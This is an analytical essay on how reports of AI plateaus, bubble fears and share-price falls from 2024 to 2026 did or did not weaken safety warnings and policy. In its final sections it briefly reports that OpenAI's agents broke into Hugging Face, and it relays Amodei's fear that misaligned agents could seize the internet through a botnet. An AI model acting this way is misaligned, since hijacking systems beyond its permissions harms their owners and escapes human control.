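Between June 2024 and February 2025, AI went through three spells of bad news. Investors asked where the revenue was, journalists reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day over a cheap Chinese model. During the same months, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, and the American vice-president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The dates and the politicians' stated reasons mostly point to causes other than the bad news, so these events are weak evidence that it had discredited the warnings.

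### Where was the revenue?

In June 2024 the venture capitalist David Cahn estimated, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, how much AI revenue would be needed to justify companies' spending on chips. He took Nvidia's expected annual revenue, which must have been about $150 billion, and doubled it because chips make up only half the cost of a data centre. He doubled it again so that the businesses using the chips, such as a start-up that rents computing power from a cloud company, could make a 50 per cent gross margin. The result was $600 billion in AI revenue for each year of spending at that rate. Even on generous assumptions about big technology companies' AI revenue, the total fell about $500 billion short. OpenAI, by far the largest seller among the start-ups, had revenue of $3.4 billion.

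Cahn expected AI to create enormous value, and thought that a glut of cheap computing would hurt investors and help start-ups. He called it a "delusion" to believe that everyone would get rich quickly because AGI was coming tomorrow.

Goldman Sachs published a more mixed report a few days later, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Its head of stock research, Jim Covello, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve and doubted that it could do complex work. In the report, the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise American productivity by about half a per cent over ten years, while one of the bank's own economists expected 9 per cent.

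Nvidia's shares lost more than a quarter of their value between mid-June and early August, but they were back at a record by October, so this was a correction. No important new model had disappointed. Some safety writers, including Piper in her August newsletter, used the occasion to ask what a real bust would do.

Cahn's question is still open. Under his formula, Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue implies that AI must now earn about $1.85 trillion for each year of spending, roughly three times his figure. AI revenue has grown faster than that requirement, though from a low base. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Investors may still lose heavily, but it was a mistake to take the missing $500 billion as a sign that the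 models would stop improving.

### The November reports

In November the doubts spread to the models themselves. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said companies were still adding chips but no longer getting smarter models. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus took this as an admission that scaling was reaching its limits.

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about AI risk, went through the other evidence in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* The Information, a technology news site, had reported on Orion, a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Sam Altman had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than its predecessor. Employees now said that it was better, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most influential believers in scaling, then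 told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, before its developers train it to be a useful assistant.)

The 2024 plateau reports suggested that AI capabilities were disappointing, but they barely moved share prices. They also encouraged people to conflate warnings with sales talk. CNN's *AI is hitting a wall just as the hype around it reaches* (2024) described investors pouring in billions on the promise that AI would accelerate, "or possibly obliterate", every aspect of modern life.

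### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its error on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50 per cent gives an error of 0.69, and 90 per cent gives 0.11. The average error over many tokens is the model's loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, as the podcast CoRecursive explains. For computing power C, the simplest form is

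L(C) = a × C^(−α)

where a and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Kaplan and colleagues found an α of about 0.05 for computing power. If a model starts with a loss of 3, the law then gives these results:

| Computing power | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.26 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 11 per cent of the remaining loss, so each successive gain is smaller and costs more. If the run in the top row cost $10 million, the one in the bottom row would cost $10 billion at the same prices. The law had therefore always predicted diminishing returns. Evidence that scaling had stopped working would have to show either that loss had stayed above the curve or that lower loss no longer made models more capable, and the press reports showed neither.

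Small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability, partly because loss is an average over mostly easy tokens. For example, a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem may contain only ten tokens that require insight. A model that raises its probability of getting each of those ten right from 10 to 90 per cent has become much better at mathematics, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.022.

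Errors also compound. A model that gets each step of a task right 98 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in about 13 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time will do so in about 61 per cent. The team behind GPT-4.5 (formerly Orion) thought that small improvements in loss could cause disproportionately large changes in a model's behaviour, according to Weights & Biases.

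But the scaling law doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says nobody on Earth predicted that. So a believer in scaling could not have proved in 2024 that the next tenfold increase would be worth the money.

### Thinking for longer

OpenAI had already previewed a different kind of model, o1, in September 2024. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models like o1 to work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers can therefore improve the answers by using more computing power on each question, without improving the underlying pretrained model. Lovely quotes an extreme example from Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000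 times longer.

Lovely concluded that pretraining, rather than deep learning as a whole, seemed to be levelling off. His main worry was the cost. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed steady gains only because it plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain needed several times as much computing power as the one before. He thought the first AI able to do advanced scientific research might cost more than human researchers. He also thought the need for scarce chips might give people a better chance of keeping control, because an AI that depended on them could not improve itself so suddenly.

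Other replies were similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, guessed at the time that pure scaling was hitting a wall but that companies had found other ways to make rapid progress. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank CFG, also pointed out that pretraining is only one part of building a model.

In December, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl warned readers not to trust industry insiders, who had been confident about scaling until they suddenly changed their story. Lovely had raised a similar suspicion about Sutskever, whose new company had much less money than its rivals and so benefited from the idea that money was no longer enough. Narayanan, Kapoor and Stroebl expected that letting models think longer would help most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding, and they doubted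 that better models would quickly change the economy.

Events soon supported the view that progress would continue. On December 20, six weeks after the Orion story, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25 per cent on FrontierMath, on which no earlier model had passed 2 per cent. The version it released in April scored about 10 per cent in Epoch AI's tests, which was still a large improvement. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on a capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

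Marcus granted that the new method was working "to some degree", and said it confirmed his claim that pure language models would not be enough. That is a fair reading of part of his 2022 essay, but o1 and o3 are still language models, trained further and given more time to work on each answer. Their success fits poorly with the essay's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

### What OpenAI's data later showed

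In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which makes it possible to check the 2024 reports. OpenAI measured each model on the same sample of OpenAI's code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

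In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

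The November 2024 reports were therefore right about pretraining at OpenAI, and the slow period lasted another year. But people who concluded that AI progress was ending were wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. Lovely was right about where the slowdown was, but wrong to expect abilities to improve more slowly than before.

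OpenAI's slow period probably did not reveal a limit on scaling either. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of research at once. This fits the report in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that Anthropic's model loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

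A shortage of good data, which OpenAI employees gave as the explanation in 2024, also does not seem to have been a hard limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run, but they suggest that developers can make up for scarce text by choosing and filtering it better.

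The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits that it used only a small sample. More importantly, broad capability indices show no matching jump in 2026. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, so OpenAI may have improved that skill in one period and pretraining in another.

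*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) treats loss as a good guide to a model's strength after pretraining but not to what reinforcement learning adds. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports that among open models with the same loss, capabilities still improved about half as fast as they did among the best open models overall. Someone who watches only pretraining loss can therefore miss about half of the progress, and many readers made roughly this mistake in 2024.

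The same history gives reason to doubt the newest short timelines. In a recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up might be the same one-off gain arriving later, rather than a sign that AI is accelerating its own development. If so, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which relies on METR's estimate for Anthropic, is probably too early.

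### The DeepSeek sell-off

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, and the company lost more market value in a day than any company ever had. An advance in AI capability caused the fall. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Within three months, Lovely's worry that reasoning would be too expensive had become much less convincing.

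Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing power, nobody would need so many chips. That follows only if computing power per task shrinks by a larger factor than AI use grows. As the shares were falling, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that use would soar, and Mowshowitz also thought the market had misread the news.

Many people also misunderstood the cost. The widely quoted $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, and left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had published that figure a month before the crash and released R1 a week before it, so the shares fell only when news that was already public became widely known. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, and that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. He was defending his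 industry's spending and arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, but his point about the trend was sound. Nvidia regained most of the loss within a month, and by summer its shares were at a record.

People worried about AI safety mostly treated R1 as a reason for more concern. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said that a closer race was usually bad for safety. Spuler's claim in *AI Hitting the Wall?* that R1 had largely ended the debate about a wall is too strong, because R1 did not show that pretraining gains had resumed. But it did show that a company with limited access to the best chips could build a reasoning model, so the sell-off it caused was not a good reason to think AI was less dangerous.

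### What policymakers did

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. California's legislature passed it in late August 2024, despite the doubts about revenue raised two months earlier in reports from Sequoia and Goldman Sachs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, six weeks before the plateau reports. In his veto message, he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe to act, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He was also under heavy pressure from the industry, so he may have had reasons he didn't state.

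DeepSeek later made his objection look stronger. The bill covered new models that cost more than $100 million to train, and V3's published training cost was about a twentieth of that. This was a problem for a safety policy that relied on training costs, but it arose because AI had become cheaper to build, not because AI had disappointed.

In June 2024, Lovely predicted that a wall would probably bring "less appetite for regulation" and a collapse in investment. Washington's immediate reaction to the plateau reports was very different. On November 19, the day CNN published its article about the wall, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. After the DeepSeek sell-off, President Trump called the Chinese model a wake-up call for American industry, and members of Congress proposed banning it from government devices.

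American policy turned against safety rules that winter, but the change began with the election. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, a week before the sell-off. At the Paris summit on February 10 and 11, Vice-President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vance dismissed safety rules because he expected AI to matter a great deal, which is nearly the opposite of concluding that the warnings were hype. Like the industry's critics, he was suspicious of large incumbents that ask for safety regulation, and he said governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

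## GPT-5, bubble talk and the dismissal of warnings in 2025

In February 2025, Vance dismissed safety rules because he expected AI to matter so much. By the end of August, after the release of GPT-5, two White House advisers were dismissing warnings about advanced AI for almost the opposite reason. They said AI was not developing as the people who gave the warnings had predicted.

### A disappointing launch

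OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Sam Altman called it "a significant step along the path to AGI", and users soon shared maps of the United States that it had mislabelled. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning, and many people missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. The company brought GPT-4o back, and Altman conceded that it had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

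A week later, *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) in the Financial Times quoted Gary Marcus, who called GPT-5 the "central icon" of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling and said that it hadn't worked. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton had tested the model on science, coding, web tasks and customer service, and found that it consistently ranked in the middle among competing models, though it was cheap and fast.

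Much of the disappointment came from the name. A new GPT number had previously meant a much larger model trained with far more computing power. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, says that GPT-5 was not significantly bigger and deserved a number more like 4.5. The article also notes that GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing trend in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. GPT-5 was a huge improvement over GPT-4 but a small one over o3, which had been released four months earlier.

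GPT-5's capabilities were therefore a real disappointment to people who had believed Altman, but only a slight one to people who had been following the trend. Ryan Greenblatt reasonably moved his timeline back a little. Others went much further. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* argued that executives had sold investors a vision that would be out of reach for a very long time. The term "AGI" also went out of fashion. Altman had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying that the term wasn't useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*).

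### The bubble remark and the 95 per cent

AI shares did not fall when GPT-5 disappointed. In mid-August Nvidia was worth $4.4 trillion, close to its record, and investors told the Financial Times that they cared more about ChatGPT's growth than about AGI.

Then, at a dinner with reporters, Altman was asked about the boom and compared it to the dotcom bubble, in which "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth", according to Fortune (2025). He also said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. Technology shares fell within days. Brady (2025), in *What CEOs are saying about the alleged AI bubble*, attributed the sell-off to fears of a bubble, while Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, blamed a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The sell-off was only a correction, and by the end of October Nvidia was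 worth $5 trillion.

The report had found, in its most quoted line, that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. They separated general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from tools built or bought for a specific task:

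| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The famous figure comes from the right-hand column. It counts every organisation without a successful task-specific tool as a failure, including the 40 per cent that never looked at one. A quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded, compared with four-fifths of those that piloted a general chatbot.

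The researchers also defined "successfully implemented" in an unusual way. A task-specific tool qualified if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so the researchers were recording opinions rather than measuring returns. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, 5 per cent is fewer than three of them. Penn (2025), in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure*, pointed out that the researchers observed projects for only six months. That is a serious flaw, because they also found that large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use.

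Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticised the study for giving no data to support its headline figure of 95 per cent, as did the trade publication BigDATAwire. Romero's *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (2025) noted that an October report from the Wharton business school found that 75 per cent of companies were already seeing positive returns. Survey results can evidently vary widely depending on who is asked and what counts as success. Even so, in December the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* repeated the 95 per cent figure as a warning sign of a bubble, without mentioning these problems.

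Challapally and colleagues do offer some evidence about what AI could not yet do. They blamed the failures mainly on tools that don't remember feedback or adapt to the job. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she preferred ChatGPT for first drafts. She trusted neither with sensitive contracts, since ChatGPT repeated the same mistakes and had to be told everything again each time. But at more than 90 per cent of the companies, workers were regularly using their own AI tools, so the study is poor evidence that AI was useless. It also has no bearing on whether more capable systems would be dangerous.

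### What the White House concluded

On August 9, two days after the launch of GPT-5, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the "doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

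Sacks did not mention share prices, and he praised the "strong improvement" in the models. He was comparing the companies' abilities, so his argument didn't depend on GPT-5 being bad. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was pleased with GPT-5, endorsed the post in *David Sacks is correct* (Marginal Revolution, 2025).

Sacks was right that the leading models were close together. But he was wrong to treat this as a failed prediction, because the best-known take-off scenario, *AI 2027*, did not have AI taking over coding at the leading company until early 2027. Close competition in August 2025 was likely whether or not a take-off was coming. Suppose its probability was 80 per cent if a take-off was coming within a few years and 90 per cent if not. Someone who had given the take-off a 40 per cent chance should then have lowered that to 37 per cent.

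Most AI risk arguments also don't depend on one company pulling ahead. Carlsmith's premises don't mention it, and many rivals with similar models could make misuse and reckless haste more likely. Sacks thought the most likely dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power, and competition does make such an alliance harder. He also said the situation could change, and in one respect it has. METR estimates that AI has helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that models have begun to speed up their own development. But no company has pulled far ahead of the others, so that part of his post has held up.

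Later that month Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Transformer reported the remark in *AI’s child safety failures are becoming unignorable*.

Krishnan didn't define "imminent", which makes the claim hard to assess. If he meant within a few months, he was right, but few forecasters had expected AGI that soon. Someone who in January 2025 gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, spread evenly over the three years, would have expected only about a 2 per cent chance of seeing it by late August. Its absence by then was almost no evidence against the forecast. GPT-5 was somewhat stronger evidence, but one model from one company could not rule out AGI within several years.

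The claim also suited the policy Krishnan favoured, because selling advanced chips abroad looks much less risky to someone who thinks nobody will use them to build AGI. In the same period he argued that America had to maximise its market share, and in September he described the race with China as a contest to get most of the world using American chips, models and applications (Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025)).

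Heikkilä and colleagues reported that doubts about progress were already influencing American policy, and cited a deal that let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. But Nvidia had announced in mid-July, more than three weeks before GPT-5 came out, that the government would license those sales. Dean Ball, who had just left his job as a White House adviser, said that most people in the administration thought the idea of an intelligence explosion was overblown. GPT-5 probably gave these officials a better argument for a policy they already preferred.

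Transformer had warned that the worst result of the launch might be to give people like Sacks a false sense of security. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The biggest fallout from GPT-5's botched launch*, predicted more lacklustre releases on the way to AGI, and more people using them to say that AI was "all hype". It acknowledged that impressive models might win policymakers back each time, but argued that advocates couldn't rely on opinion swinging with every launch.

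### Two technical arguments for a slowdown

Better arguments that progress would slow appeared that autumn, and they came from people who took the dangers of AI seriously.

In October Toby Ord estimated how much computing power companies would need if they relied on reinforcement learning, which had produced the reasoning models. He started from OpenAI's charts for o1. To raise the model's score on a mathematics exam from about 20 to about 80 per cent, OpenAI could give it roughly 100 times as much computing power to think about each question. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much. In general, if a gain requires multiplying thinking by *k*, then

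reinforcement learning must grow by a factor of k²

Ord combined this with earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in thinking helps about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the increase from one GPT generation to the next. Reinforcement learning would have to grow by a factor of 1,000², or a million, to match the gain from one such increase in pretraining.

Companies had not noticed how much compute it took to scale up reinforcement learning because they had started with so little of it. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once both use 100, the same increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had indicated in July that its Grok 4 model already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.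 Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly exhausted.

Ord's calculation is convincing for the one method it covers, and nobody has shown that the squared relationship was wrong for o1. But it was a poor guide to 2026. The best score on FrontierMath more than doubled in nine months, and models with the same pretraining loss kept getting more capable. The estimate rests on one exam and one early model, and it assumes a fixed training method, while companies kept finding better tasks and better ways to train on them. Pretraining also began to improve quickly again. Ord never offered his calculation as a reason to stop worrying, and his own timeline still allows for transformative AI within five years.

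Ilya Sutskever made the other argument in November, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling, he said, because they knew that more data and computing power would give a better model, which made it a safe way to spend money. But data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He concluded that it was time for research again, "just with big computers".

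Sutskever thought the deeper problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. This would explain how a model could do brilliantly on tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when told about the second.

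Sutskever was partly right, because delayed research seems to explain much of OpenAI's jump in pretraining in 2026. But much of that research made larger training runs worthwhile again, so scaling had not ended. His complaint about generalisation is harder to test, but AI's spread into research and long software tasks suggests it matters less than it seemed to in 2025.

People who quoted Sutskever as an authority on the end of scaling often left out his timeline. He expected AI that could learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, in 5 to 20 years. Taken together, his views gave no support to Krishnan's claim that worrying about AGI was a distraction.

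### "Undeterred"

Garrison Lovely gave the fullest account of the AI safety community's reaction in December, when he interviewed 20 of its members for MIT Technology Review. In the introduction, also published as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, he reported that most of their timelines had grown slightly longer over the previous year. They regarded the talk of a bubble as a "speed bump" and thought Washington was overreacting to a short-term disappointment.

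Yoshua Bengio accepted that people had oversold AGI, perhaps for commercial reasons, but said GPT-5 was roughly in line with the trends. Jeffrey Ladish, who studies AI security, had changed his mind more. He had expected companies to start fully automating AI research in about three years, and now thought it would take five or six, partly because good data was scarcer than he had expected. "Thank God we have more time," he said. But he was alarmed that people thought progress had stopped, because he knew from using the models that it hadn't.

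Being relieved that AGI was further away is largely compatible with being frustrated that politicians were relaxing, although Lovely saw a near contradiction between the two. A delay gives more time to prepare, and politicians who relax may not use it.

Several of the interviewees said their case had never depended on short timelines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it "isn't about imminence". He argued that if astronomers found that a huge asteroid would hit the Earth in 2067, nobody would suggest waiting until 2066 to think about it. David Krueger thought that countries might need decades to agree on controls, which would make the problem urgent even if dangerous systems were decades away. Helen Toner told Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should be working on it.

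Russell had also estimated a 75 per cent chance that the breakthroughs the industry needed would not come in time to stop the bubble from bursting. In August he had compared the mood to the start of the AI winter of the 1980s, when funding and interest collapsed after AI disappointed people. One of the best-known people warning about AI therefore thought a bust more likely than not. A bust would support his forecast, though many people would presumably count it against him.

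Toner, however, feared that some of her colleagues were setting themselves up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment. She expected that when 2027 passed without AGI, people would say that nobody should listen to them again, even if they had given it only a 20 per cent chance. She thought this would be unfair and would also hurt people who worried about AI but had never predicted a date. Krueger, who had a similar fear, was surprised by how much attention the 2027 stories had received and irritated that people kept assuming he believed them.

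Both described a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Neither had evidence that this had happened yet, but Krishnan's post was a fair example of what they expected. He had declared the prediction false more than two years before the end of 2027.

Daniel Kokotajlo was less troubled. He called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest" and said that his group had always expected critics to declare it discredited in 2028. He still thought an intelligence explosion would probably come within five to ten years, and that people would then remember *AI 2027* as closer to the truth than anything else written in 2025. He may be right, but his prediction does not address Toner's worry about what politicians would do in the meantime.

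Geoffrey Hinton thought the warnings had gained support from people who are hard to dismiss, such as Eric Schmidt. The two had recently explained the dangers to Shanghai's party secretary, a member of China's Politburo. Hinton came away believing that because many of China's leaders are engineers, they understood the dangers better than America's leaders did. Lovely's interviews are good evidence of what committed people thought, but they can't show whether the public or legislators had stopped listening. The laws are better evidence of that.

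### The laws of late 2025

Advocates' two most important bills became law in the months after GPT-5's release, which suggests that they did not lose much of their political capital because of it.

California's SB 53 was a successor to the bill that Gavin Newsom had vetoed. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, urged Newsom to oppose it. OpenAI wrote to him suggesting that California treat companies as complying if they had signed the European Union's code of practice. The legislature passed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th, seven weeks after the launch of GPT-5 and exactly a year after his veto.

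New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, before GPT-5's release, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. Transformer reported in August that lobbyists were spending $41,000 a month to defeat it. Leading the Future, a network of political committees with over $100 million from investors and technology executives, later targeted Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, who was running for Congress. This spending suggests that the bill's opponents still took its supporters seriously.

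Both laws were weaker than advocates had hoped. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Hochul insisted on changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, greatly reduced its fines and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. But neither governor justified the compromises by saying that AI had stalled. Newsom's objections dated from 2024, and Hochul's changes followed months of lobbying.

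The federal government was more hostile, and had been since before GPT-5. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican leaders tried to revive the idea in a defence bill that autumn and failed again. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Trump resorted to one because Congress had refused to act.

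Trump's stated reasons for the order were the burden of fifty different sets of rules and the need to beat China. Disbelief in the warnings may well have contributed too, since Sacks, one of the order's main supporters, had declared the doomers wrong in August. The timing shows only that this disbelief wasn't the original cause.

Some members of Congress were still interested in the dangers of AGI after GPT-5's release. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in June at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. At the end of September, less than two months after the release, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced systems for dangers that included loss of control. The bill did not pass.

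Advocates were not solely responsible for these results. Hawley was also investigating Meta over chatbots that had "sensual" conversations with children, and worries about child safety had helped turn Senator Marsha Blackburn against the ban on state laws. As Remmelt had largely predicted, some of the support for regulating AI came from people who had never relied on a forecast of AGI. Forecasters could therefore have lost trust without much effect on the votes.

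The loss is clearest inside the White House, where advocates had little influence to begin with, and it did not last. By spring 2026, Sacks had left his post and officials were discussing government reviews of powerful models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. They changed their minds after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that they considered it a national security threat.

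## Warnings, share prices and politics in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, White House officials were worried about models like Mythos but did not want to slow the industry down. In September the heads of the biggest AI companies called for a slowdown, and AI shares fell. They fell much further in November, after voters backed limits on data centres. In both episodes the political event came before the fall in prices, whereas Leicht, Piper and Todd had all expected investors or users to be disappointed first and politics to follow.

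### A resignation and an essay

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make that decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and said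 the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

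He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but slowly enough to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it.

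Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023. Models then could barely act as agents, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn what goes wrong from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

This is a case for emergency measures, so it depends on dates much more than Carlsmith's argument does. If no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, people will probably say Amodei was wrong. He could fairly answer that he said only that one "could" be possible within a year, and that he gave no probability.

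Other executives agreed. Sam Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, *'Dario is right'*, Yahoo News, 2026). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

### Chipmakers fell and their customers rose

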